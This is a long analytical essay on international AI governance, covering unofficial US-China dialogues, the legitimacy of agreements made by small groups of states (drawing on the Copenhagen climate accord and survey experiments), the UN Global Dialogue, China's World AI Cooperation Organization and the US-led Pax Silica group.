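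Edelman argues that Track II talks let people try out ideas while their governments keep "total deniability". Officials seldom have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study, so they can use the work of people who do. He accepts that Track II participants have no better access than official negotiators and that governments can ignore their proposals. His colleague Ryan Hass adds that progress is uneven and that some meetings seem to achieve nothing.

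Unofficial talks might also help governments prepare for official ones. Hass calls the Biden administration's one official meeting with China on AI "shambolic", because both sides came unprepared and with different expectations of the agenda. Experts who have spent years discussing the subject could at least warn each government what the other will want to talk about. Hass and Edelman both take part in the Brookings dialogue, so they have an interest in its reputation, though neither credits it with a particular agreement.

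Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has produced public statements. Wasil and Durgin list Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua among the main signatories, along with the Western computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. In 2023 the participants called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. They also wanted governments to agree on red lines, and to require the immediate shutdown of any AI system that crossed them. Before releasing their most advanced models, developers would have to satisfy regulators that the models would not cross these lines.

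These proposals are more demanding than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, probably because the people who signed them did not have to carry them out. They show that some leading scientists in both countries fear the same dangers, but they are much weaker evidence of what either government would do. The deniability that makes these talks possible also makes them a weak signal in Kydd's terms, because a government with bad intentions could let its professors attend with almost no risk to itself. A prompt warning through the new US-China incident channel would be better evidence of good faith, because the sender would be admitting a failure it might have been able to hide.

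## Whether others accept an agreement made by a few

Governments that write AI rules in a small group usually want others to follow the rules too. They cannot order anyone to do so, so it matters whether others see the rules as legitimate. Political scientists distinguish between legitimacy based on procedure, such as who has a say in a decision, and legitimacy based on performance, meaning what the decision achieves. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) illustrates the difference. People may accept the World Health Organization because it prevents epidemics, or reject the International Monetary Fund because some states have more weight in its decisions than others.

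When a few governments make an agreement without the others, they start at a disadvantage on procedure and have to hope that their results make up for it. If ten governments develop a test that reliably catches dangerous AI models, others may adopt it because it works. But showing that it works could take years, and until then other governments have little to judge except how the ten developed it.

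### The Copenhagen Accord

The Copenhagen Accord on climate change shows how much procedure can matter. A few governments agreed to it, but it failed to win formal acceptance at the UN climate conference that opened in Copenhagen on 7 December 2009. Nearly 200 countries sent delegations. The conference decides by consensus, so a few determined countries can block a decision.

On the second day of the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, the Guardian published a leaked draft agreement that the Danish hosts had shown to only some governments. Developing countries were already negotiating over official texts, and many saw the draft as an attempt by rich countries to replace those texts. The Danes said it was only a paper for consultation, but the leak made delegates suspicious of anything else the hosts might propose.

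When the official talks stalled, the Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, turned to a smaller group of leaders and ministers from 25 to 30 countries, including vulnerable ones such as the Maldives and Ethiopia. They worked on a new text during the last two days but could not agree on how outsiders would check what China and India did about their emissions. On the evening of 18 December, President Barack Obama joined a meeting of the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa, and the five leaders agreed on "international consultations and analysis" that would respect national sovereignty. The European Union, which was not at the meeting, had wanted a stronger agreement but accepted the result afterwards. Obama announced the deal to the press and flew home before most delegations had seen the text.

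Rasmussen brought the accord to the full conference at about three in the morning and gave delegates an hour to consider it. Tuvalu, Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan were among the countries that objected. Tuvalu, a low-lying island state, feared that the accord's 2°C limit on warming would not save it. Delegates also objected that a few leaders had written the text outside a negotiation in which every state was supposed to be equal. Many developing countries, including the Maldives, still wanted the conference to adopt the accord, which promised poorer countries $30 billion over three years and set a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020. After hours of argument, the conference decided only to "take note" of it. The accord therefore had no formal standing under the UN climate convention, although about 140 countries later associated themselves with it.

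The five governments that made the final bargain included the two largest emitters, the United States and China, so including the main rival was not enough to make the agreement acceptable to everyone else. If Washington and Beijing agreed on strict rules for frontier AI, they could face the same complaint from countries given only an hour to read the text.

### What changed in Cancún

Mexico hosted the next conference, in Cancún in late 2010, and changed the procedure more than the substance. Its foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, promised that there would be no hidden text. She still used small groups, but pairs of ministers, usually one from a developed and one from a developing country, consulted the other delegations on each difficult subject and reported back. All the delegations received the final draft before the closing session.

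The conference adopted the Cancún Agreements on 11 December. They included the main parts of the Copenhagen Accord: the 2°C goal, the two funding promises, a new climate fund and the consultations on developing countries' actions. Governments' emission pledges also entered the UN process, although the conference again only took note of them. Bolivia objected to the whole package, but Espinosa replied that consensus did not give one country a veto and declared it adopted.

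The open procedure probably helped, but other things had changed too. Governments had had a year to study the accord, most had already associated themselves with it, and few expected Cancún to produce a full treaty. The United States had also cut climate aid to Bolivia and Ecuador after they opposed the accord, which gave poorer countries another reason to go along. Still, the episode shows that a wider body can adopt the content of a small group's agreement once its members have had a chance to examine it, and that a host can use small groups without provoking a revolt if the other states can see what those groups are doing.

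### Experiments on procedure and results

Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg used a survey experiment to try to separate the effects of procedure and performance on people's confidence in international organisations. In late 2016 they surveyed 5,721 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States about the UN's work on military conflict, its work on climate change, and the IMF. Some people first read a short statement about the organisation, for example that it holds its meetings in public, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. The table shows how much each kind of statement raised average confidence compared with the control group.

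| | Democratic quality | Technocratic quality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Open decision-making: 0.425 | Efficient decision-making: 0.460 | Equal say in decisions: 0.256 |
| Performance | Support for democracy within countries: 0.528 | Solving problems: 0.368 | Equal sharing of benefits: 0.383 |

All six effects were statistically significant, so both procedure and performance mattered. An equal say, which small groups deny to outsiders, had the smallest effect, and it was not significant in any of the three policy fields when Dellmuth and colleagues analysed them separately. Efficiency, which small groups are supposed to offer, had almost twice the effect. Openness also had a comparatively large effect, which suggests that the Danish hosts might have lost less support if they had published their draft themselves than they did when it leaked.

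The experiment may understate the anger of people who feel left out. Dellmuth and colleagues used only positive statements, and they note that people tend to react more strongly to negative ones. Bernauer and Gampfer found that excluding civil society groups from climate negotiations reduced the legitimacy of the negotiations in people's eyes, and adding them increased it. People paid more attention to such changes than to an arrangement that stayed the same. If governments react similarly, taking away a seat could do more damage than never offering one.

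Gampfer (2016), in *Minilateralism or the UNFCCC*, tested support for small climate agreements more directly. In his conjoint experiments, people chose between proposals whose features varied at random, which let him estimate the effect of each feature. Respondents in nationally representative samples from the United States and India generally gave small-group agreements little support. Support rose when the agreement combined benefits reserved for members with sanctions against countries that stayed out.

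Sanctions may make the public in member countries more willing to join a club, but they are unlikely to improve the sanctioned countries' view of it. The same sanctions that increase a government's legitimacy at home could therefore reduce it abroad.

Citizens also have less influence than the negotiating officials over whether an agreement spreads. Researchers at Linköping University collected almost a thousand responses from government and non-government attendees at UN climate conferences. Most preferred forums led by states and open to many countries, like the UN convention. Support for clubs was weak everywhere except Europe and North America. Europeans favoured economic clubs such as the OECD, while North Americans favoured climate clubs such as the Major Economies Forum. People seem to find clubs more acceptable when their own governments belong to them.

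Wider participation can also make it easier for a government to accept costs. For *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* (2022), Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and Britain whether they approved of a carbon tax. About 53 per cent approved if their country acted alone, and 59 per cent if other major economies introduced one too. Among people who first read that experts expected the policy to prevent most of the damage from climate change, wider participation raised approval from 57 to 62 per cent. Among those who read that it would prevent only a little, wider participation made almost no difference.

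The survey question was about what other major economies would do, and no respondent was judging a rule written by other countries. But a government might find it easier to win public support for asking its AI companies to accept expensive tests if China's companies had to do the same. The last result suggests that including more countries in an agreement adds little public support if people think the agreement will not work.

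### Experiments on AI

Two teams have run similar experiments on AI. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, came closest to testing whether a small group can be legitimate. In summer 2024 they surveyed 45,135 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China. Each person compared pairs of proposals for international rules on AI. Each proposal had 40, 80, 120 or 160 participating countries. The proposals also differed in subject, enforcement and who had led the drafting: the UN, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together.

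In an experiment by Gallego and colleagues, people preferred proposals with many participants, and in every country surveyed they preferred the UN as leader. They also supported some forms of enforcement, so they wanted more than the loosest agreement that everyone could sign. However, the smallest group in the experiment had 40 members, four times as many as the International Network. The proposals gave the number of participants without naming them, so the results cannot show whether people would accept a smaller agreement that included both the United States and China. The survey also covered no country in Africa or Latin America, where most governments had been outside the main AI forums.

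Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, covered more of those regions with a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents chose among proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that favoured safety than one that favoured innovation. The advantage of international rules over national ones was about a quarter as large, though it was greater for AI in warfare than for AI in workplaces or policing.

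Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. This is consistent with the earlier survey, because a person can prefer national rules and still want the UN to lead if international rules are made. Public demand for international rules is therefore weakest in the two countries whose participation matters most. Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary which countries would take part, so neither team has tested the effect of leaving out a particular rival.

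### How many countries are left out

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of an advisory body to the UN secretary-general, counted the countries taking part in seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement. Only the seven members of the G7 took part in all of them, and no other country could have, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement. More important, 118 countries, or 61 per cent of the UN's membership, took part in none.

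Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describe these 118 countries as excluded. Some certainly were, since nobody outside the G7 could join its statement. But the count shows only that they were absent, and some governments may have lacked the staff to take part or seen no reason to. The *AI Governance International Evaluation Index* of 2025 found that only six of the 40 countries it covered had signed all five of the texts it counted. The other 34 likewise include both countries that could not sign a text and countries that chose not to.

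Most of the absent countries are developing ones, and few could build frontier AI. Camelli and de Mooij cite International Telecommunication Union figures showing that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub. These countries still have to live with the technology and often with other governments' rules for it. Okolo and Raji (2026) point out in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that the OECD's principles and the EU's AI Act are gaining influence elsewhere, although most developing countries had no part in writing them.

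The absence of some states probably affects the content of the rules as well as their acceptance. The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 divides risks differently from the EU's law, and covers environmental damage, including electronic waste and the water that data centres use, along with unemployment, biased systems and the loss of local knowledge and cultural identity. Okolo and Raji link the environmental concern to Africa's experience of pollution from mining and oil. These problems received much less attention at the Bletchley summit than misuse and loss of control. A government that worries mainly about them could accept every finding on catastrophic risk and still see little reason to adopt a testing standard that doesn't cover them.

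China is not among the 118 countries, because it had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the G20's AI principles, but Chinese institutions still argue for wider inclusion. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, proposes a framework centred on the UN. It calls for equal access to AI and better representation of countries at different levels of development, and criticises export controls as a form of zero-sum thinking.

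China has an interest in this argument, because American allies are a minority in the UN. Its interests also differ from those of the countries it hopes to win over. American and Chinese companies together run more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. A country with none may see China as one of the powers that will write the rules. Admitting China to the testing group would answer its complaint but would not directly help the other absent countries.

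### Joining an agreement that others wrote

When a small group of states expands, it has to ask latecomers to accept terms they did not write. *Protecting Future Generations Through Minilateralism* (Huseby, Hovi and Skodvin, 2024) defends climate clubs of this kind, provided that any country can join by paying a "membership fee", such as spending 1 per cent of its national income each year on cutting emissions. The club could reward outsiders for joining or penalise them for staying out.

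Huseby, Hovi and Skodvin are responding to the political theorist Robyn Eckersley, who called exclusive climate groups "elitist, procedurally unjust, self-serving". They ask whether a club deserves support, which is separate from whether it gets any. Their answer depends mainly on whether the club does more good than the alternative, though they also look for respect for human rights, honest administration, sound procedures and proportionate penalties. They imagine that Russia, China and Iran form a club for nuclear disarmament and encourage other nuclear powers to join. They argue that it would be odd to call such a club illegitimate just because it was not democratic.

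Huseby and colleagues also reject the idea that an institution needs a respectable origin. They argue that a climate club that now prevents serious harm should not lose support because of how it began. By this standard, the objectors in Copenhagen should have cared less about who wrote the accord and more about what it would do. This standard is easier to accept when the benefits are already visible. But the delegates had an hour to judge promises that governments might not keep, and how those governments had treated them was reasonable evidence of how they might behave later.

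The argument applies only partly to AI testing. A group could publish its entry conditions, such as having a competent testing body and protecting confidential results, and admit any country that met them. Neither the International Network nor the Bletchley testing group has such a rule. Published conditions would help a country like Brazil more than China, because members worried about leaks would be unlikely to admit a rival just because it met the conditions on paper. Members would also have to make sure that poorer countries could meet the conditions, perhaps by helping to train their testers.

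RIFS Potsdam (2026) notes that climate clubs have to balance ambition against legitimacy as they grow. In Huseby and colleagues' model, the fee helps because countries unwilling to make the effort stay outside.

### The New Delhi declaration

The declaration from the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi had open membership and required almost nothing of those that joined. About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All*. The National (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the text when India announced it. The organisations were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later, bringing the total to 91 (89 countries and the two organisations). An Indian embassy's list has 87 countries.

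The declaration reached countries that earlier texts had not. Bhutan, Nepal and Tanzania endorsed it along with the United States and China, and MeriTalk lists Iran among the signatories, but more than half of the UN's members have not endorsed it.

Its seven pillars are wider access to AI resources, economic growth, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and efficient systems. These are closer to many developing countries' priorities than the Bletchley agenda was. The text also stresses respect for national sovereignty. Fortune (2026) reported that some people who had hoped for a real shift in AI governance left with mixed feelings.

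Nawar argues in *Global AI governance at a crossroads* that the United States rejected the 2025 Paris statement because it opened the door to international constraints, and signed the New Delhi declaration because it was voluntary and created no such opening. But the Paris statement was not binding either, so Washington's reported dislike of its wording may have mattered as much as any fear of future constraints.

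The New Delhi declaration scores close to zero on strictness multiplied by coverage because it requires almost nothing, although its signatories control nearly all frontier AI. This score may be too harsh, since smaller states can cite the declaration when they ask for access or a place in later talks. But its 89 signatures are weak evidence that the same governments would accept a strict standard, and mainly show that few governments saw any disadvantage in signing.

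### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN includes all its member states by right, so no host has to choose which countries to invite. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a 40-member scientific panel to inform it. Accredited companies, universities and civil society groups could join the member states at the first meeting, held over two days in Geneva, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

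Equal access left little time for each participant. The two plenary segments reserved for governments were due to last three and a half hours, or just over a minute for each of the UN's 193 members. The session on safe and trustworthy AI ran at the same time as the one on human rights, so a delegate attending alone had to choose between them.

Many countries still prefer the Dialogue. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes this to their experience with tax and debt, where they have struggled to change systems that others designed. They hope to avoid depending on AI technology and rules that they did not help to develop. The Council also argues that the Dialogue's legitimacy rests partly on the chance that it will produce concrete outcomes, so it could lose support if it produces none, even though it includes everyone.

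The Assembly gave the Dialogue limited means to produce anything. Governments exchange views there but do not negotiate, and the UN provided no new money for it from its regular budget. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap* (2026) summarises the scientific panel's preliminary report, which covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, the environmental harm from computing, and the lack of good ways to evaluate AI agents. The panel also found that AI governance is largely voluntary and mostly happens inside companies. According to Tech Policy Press, the panel warned that policymakers might not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act.

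The main proposal from Geneva was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives without creating a world regulator. Smaller coalitions could pool computing power or develop shared standards, for example on detecting deepfakes, and other countries could adopt their work. Costa Rica suggested agreeing by 2027 on a minimum that would make national rules compatible. Chatham House thinks this minimum could include common terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that other countries can use. It does not expect the plan to constrain the United States or China.

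Camelli and de Mooij went further in a roadmap they proposed before the meeting, which governments could negotiate over the first two Dialogues. It included a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure. They accept that the G7 and the OECD can move faster on technical standards, but argue that only the UN can bring all the affected countries together. Their framework would let every government discuss the subject of Bletchley's closed session. States would be unlikely to share their most sensitive testing techniques at the UN, so some work would have to stay in smaller groups.

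The proposed arrangement resembles the Cancún climate conference, which considered texts prepared by small groups. Unlike the Global Dialogue, however, that conference had the power to adopt the texts it received. If a few governments agreed on strict AI rules, they could present them in Geneva, but the other delegations could not amend or approve them there. Governments would first have to give the Dialogue power to negotiate, or send the text to the General Assembly, whose resolutions on such matters do not bind states. The next Dialogue is due in May 2027.

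## Rival alliances and the pressure to choose between them

A government that dislikes its place in existing forums can found its own instead of waiting for the UN to offer a better one, as China did in July 2026 with the World AI Cooperation Organization. Members of an existing group can also try to get outsiders to join by withholding something valuable from them. The United States has built up such a group, Pax Silica, and has considered telling its partners that they cannot also belong to the Chinese organisation.

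### Why states found competing organisations

In "Contested Multilateralism" (2014), the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane describe how states use one international institution to challenge the rules or purpose of another. Dissatisfied states can move an issue to an existing body that suits them better, which Morse and Keohane call regime shifting, or set up a new body, which they call competitive regime creation. States usually do this after members who like the present rules have blocked reform from within. Even the threat of an alternative can help dissatisfied states, because defenders of the old institution may make concessions to keep them.

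States can be dissatisfied with an institution they belong to, and some respond by founding another. Germany, Denmark and Spain belonged to the International Energy Agency when they led the founding of a separate agency for renewable energy in 2009. They thought the older body paid too much attention to fossil fuels and nuclear power. China belonged to the World Bank when it proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2013, but its share of the votes was small for the size of its economy. The United States urged its allies to stay out of the new bank. Britain applied anyway in March 2015, Germany, France and Italy followed within days, and the bank had 57 founding members.

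### From the 2023 initiative to the World AI Cooperation Organization

In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. In the initiative, China opposed forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI and supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern the technology. China also asked states that supply AI abroad to respect other countries' sovereignty, as The Next Web points out.

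China's premier, Li Qiang, formally proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 at a conference in Shanghai. Guests came from 73 countries and regions, according to Fudan University. Xi Jinping promoted the idea later that year at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting, Brookings reports. On 17 June 2026, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*). The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the organisation as a response to developing countries that wanted a fairer share of AI.

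Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The founders included 12 Asian and 10 African countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

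The total had risen by eight countries to 37 by 7 August, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. The Next Web reported 38 about a week later.

Much of what China offered alongside the new organisation was practical help. According to the Chinese business magazine Caixin Global, Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI centres run with regional groups such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Slovak think tank CEIAS, doubts that all of this is new. She describes the organisation as mostly a container for work China already does with individual countries, and notes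 that little is known about its funding.

### Whether exclusion led China to found it

Chinese leaders describe the organisation as a remedy for exclusion. Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", DW reported, and warned of new "historical injustices". But China had supported an international AI institution two weeks before Britain kept it out of the testing session, so that exclusion can't have given China the idea of a rival body. Li made his proposal five months before Pax Silica existed, so Pax Silica can't have been the cause either.

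However, China had already faced some exclusion before the 2023 initiative. The United States had been restricting chip sales to China for a year, and the G7 had begun its own work on AI principles without China. The British press had also reported that Chinese officials might be admitted to only half of the Bletchley summit. Any of this could have influenced the initiative.

The organisation's plans are better evidence of China's aims than its dates. If China had mainly wanted to replace what it missed at Bletchley and in the International Network, it would probably have founded a body to test models. Instead, it has promised training, regional centres and weather warnings. A closer substitute appeared in Geneva a week before the signing in Shanghai. Brookings reports that a Chinese state research academy launched an initiative there asking organisations worldwide to pool their methods and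 resources for evaluating AI models. The initiative has no treaty or member governments, so China has put much less diplomatic effort into an alternative for testing than into one for development.

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an organisation that campaigns for free expression, gives CEIAS a different explanation. He thinks China builds parallel institutions to make its approach to governing technology, including state control of information, seem normal. Their members can then promote that approach in more influential forums. SESEC also groups the new organisation with the World Data Organization, another body that China hosts, in Beijing. Blablová adds that a standing group of partners could support China's positions at the UN and open markets for its AI. China would have wanted these benefits even if it had been included in every testing session.

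Exclusion may still have influenced the form of the organisation. In 2023 China favoured discussing an institution within the UN, but according to Caixin Global the one it founded is outside the UN system. Perhaps China lost patience with the UN, or wanted a body it could lead. Being left out of Western groups also gave China a good argument to use with other excluded countries. But not all the founders had been excluded. Brazil had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and took part in the G7's discussions in June 2026 as a partner country, then helped found China's organisation a month later.

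China would probably have created an organisation like this anyway. Exclusion more plausibly helped it find members, but to show this a researcher would need to know why the other founders signed.

### Making it costly to stay out

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed penalising countries that stay outside a climate agreement. Club members agree on a minimum domestic carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff does not vary with the carbon emitted in making a product, because its purpose is to make countries join.

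Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and calculated which of them would join a climate club at carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs on non-members from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, the only stable clubs hardly cut emissions. At carbon prices of up to $25, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $50, this took a tariff of roughly 5 per cent or more, and at $100 even a 10 per cent tariff left the club well short of full participation.

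High carbon prices are much harder to enforce because the cost of joining the club rises quickly with the price, while the penalty from a given tariff stays the same. Suppose a country's exports to the club are worth 10 per cent of its national income. If its exporters bear the whole cost of a 3 per cent tariff, the country loses about 0.3 per cent of its income by staying out. In simple climate models, doubling the carbon price roughly doubles the cut in emissions and quadruples its total cost, so going from $25 to $100 would make joining about 16 times as expensive.

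The club can also carry out its threat without much harm to its members. A small tariff tends to benefit the countries that impose it, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep the market. If punishing outsiders hurt the members a lot, outsiders might not believe the threat.

Governments had already used trade restrictions in this way to protect the ozone layer. The parties to the Montreal Protocol of 1987 agreed to stop buying the main ozone-damaging chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and to stop selling to them by 1993. They also planned restrictions on products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party could escape the ban if it showed that it met the protocol's requirements.

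Every UN member state had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009, but its limits on trade with non-parties were only part of the reason. China and India stayed out at first because they wanted help to pay for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund for developing countries, which already had ten extra years to make the required cuts. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Because both countries faced a penalty for staying out and were offered money to join, it is hard to say how much either incentive would have achieved alone.

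Both cases depend on a benefit that is valuable and hard to get elsewhere. Let b be what the benefit is worth to a state, r the share of it that the state could replace from other sources, and k the cost of meeting the club's conditions. The state should accept the conditions if

(1 − r)b > k.

The first members of the Montreal Protocol already consumed most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, so a country outside it had few other customers or suppliers. An AI club without China faces a harder task, because China is both its main rival and a large supplier.

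### Pax Silica and its declarations

The United States launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025 to secure the supplies AI depends on, including minerals, energy, chips and data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the American technology think tank ITIF, names the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel as the seven founders. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs confirms the list in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the "Pax Silica Summit"* (2025).

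Later totals vary, mainly because people count the EU and Taiwan differently. Ten more partners signed at a second summit in June 2026, including Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU, whose signature the European Commission announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Brookings puts the total after the summit at 24, and Italy joined in July, making 25. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, and excluding it also gives 25. Bean lists complaints that the group is non-binding and unfocused and leaves out Canada and Mexico, but still thinks it is well placed for its task.

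The June summit also produced the AI Opportunity Statement, which 35 governments signed. Its formal text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan), supports light regulation, private investment and joint exports of AI technology to other countries. It does not include a testing plan or require signatories to avoid Chinese products.

Members have received little so far that they could not get elsewhere. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post describes the main benefit of Pax Silica as access to shared investment opportunities, while the AI Opportunity Statement is largely symbolic. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that the available records did not show how much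 of this the government had committed or spent by mid-November. The department had also invited bids for a system to verify sensitive cargo, starting in Panama, with awards of up to $50 million each.

On 15 November 2026 ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, which sets out a common way of identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure and calls for stronger enforcement of national rules that protect both, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The governments also proposed five working groups, including one on the security of AI and another on supply chains. The declaration covers the transfer of technology to "hostile actors" but does not name China.

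All seven founders of Pax Silica signed it, along with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. None of the 11 partners that had joined in June and July signed. They include the Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. The signing took place at a retreat for founders, so the short list may only reflect who was there. But if the working groups admit only these ten countries, most of Washington's partners will be partial participants, much as China was at Bletchley.

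China's foreign ministry objected the next day, when spokesperson Mao Ning called AI a resource shared by all humanity and opposed political divisions in governing it, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026). *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that the ministry holds that countries should not form "exclusive blocs". China raised almost the same objection in its 2023 initiative. In the same weeks, Washington and Beijing were preparing for bilateral talks on AI risks.

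Any country can join Nordhaus's climate club by adopting the carbon price, and the club works best when every country does. Pax Silica, by contrast, is an American group that wants to reduce its members' dependence on China and has offered China no terms of entry. It can therefore put pressure on the countries in between, but it gives China no reason to change its behaviour and encourages it to find other suppliers and partners.

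### Trusted partners at the G7

Access to the best American models could be a much stronger inducement than a modest investment fund. At their summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, the G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" such access, including to models from Anthropic, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The scheme was still under discussion when the summit ended on 17 June, the same day Wang Yi issued his invitation to all countries.

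A scheme like this could reward governments that protect models from theft or misuse. To influence countries outside it, the scheme would need to have published conditions and be dependable. Blablová mentions that the United States briefly required export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models, and thinks such sudden changes could make China look like the steadier partner. A country in the trusted group that still fears losing access has good reason to keep a Chinese supplier in reserve.

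The discussion also shows that American leverage extends to allies. Most G7 members have no frontier AI developer, so they were negotiating over their own access as well as other countries'. The more the United States uses access to pressure its allies, the more reason they have to pay for alternatives.

### The draft letter

In the summer of 2026 the US State Department drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that signing the Pax Silica declaration was a commitment they could not combine with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Officials wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Reuters described the draft on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*.

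The draft did not mention China or its organisation, but an American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways". The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that making trade and technology political would hold back AI everywhere.

Reuters could not find out when the department planned to send the letter or whether it would change the text first. The draft was undated, and the department refused to comment. The Next Web reported later in August that the letter was still unsent, and there has been no public confirmation since that anyone received it. Countries may have learned of the warning from the press anyway. By 13 September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* described Washington as signalling that a country might not be able to stay in both groups.

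The demand has a weak basis in what the governments signed. Pax Silica's declaration is not binding, and it has only 25 signatories, so at least ten of the 35 addressees would have been told they were bound by a commitment they had never made.

### Kazakhstan in both camps

Kazakhstan is the only state known to have joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation. It signed the American declaration in June and helped found the Chinese body three weeks later. It was still the only state in both on 22 October, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. The two groups have 25 and 38 signatories, or 62 in total when Kazakhstan is counted once. The AI Opportunity Statement is harder to compare because the text published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan does not list its signatories.

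Many middle powers are joining everything, according to a CSIS report cited by Science and Technology Daily. This is true of broad texts like the New Delhi declaration, which the United States and China both signed, but much less true of the groups that each of them leads, which have surprisingly few members in common. The American warning can't explain the difference, because most countries had made their choice before Reuters reported it. Many of China's partners may never have been offered a place in Pax Silica.

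Kazakhstan's reasons are fairly clear, as it exports oil, wants an AI industry and cannot supply the technology itself. RUSI reports that both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia chips, and that the first was delayed while the country waited for an American export licence. Kazakhstan has since agreed with an American developer on plans for a $10 billion data centre site with 100,000 advanced chips. China provides other parts of its AI industry. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi at the Shanghai conference and, according to Caixin Global, offered to host the new organisation's office for Central Asia.

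The United States could threaten to withhold chips, which Kazakhstan would struggle to replace. But it also wants Kazakhstan's critical minerals, and the Jerusalem Post reports that China has used its near-monopolies over such minerals as a weapon in the tariff war. Expelling Kazakhstan might push a supplier towards China, on which the United States is trying to depend less. Kazakhstan knows that carrying out the threat would hurt both countries. Members of Nordhaus's club, by contrast, gain slightly from a small tariff on outsiders, so they have no reason to hesitate to impose one.

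China analyst Rui Ma, quoted by The Next Web, argued that Washington might lose more than it gained from the letter. She wrote that other countries would see one power restricting supplies and the other offering open technology, and that alliances can change when incentives do.

### Open-weight models and withheld access

The open technology she meant consists mostly of models whose weights Chinese developers have published. The Next Web reports that Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google's open Gemma models and 227 million for Meta's Llama during 2026. Downloads measure use imperfectly, because one developer may download a model many times, but the figures are still some evidence that a government refused access to an American model could soon find an alternative.

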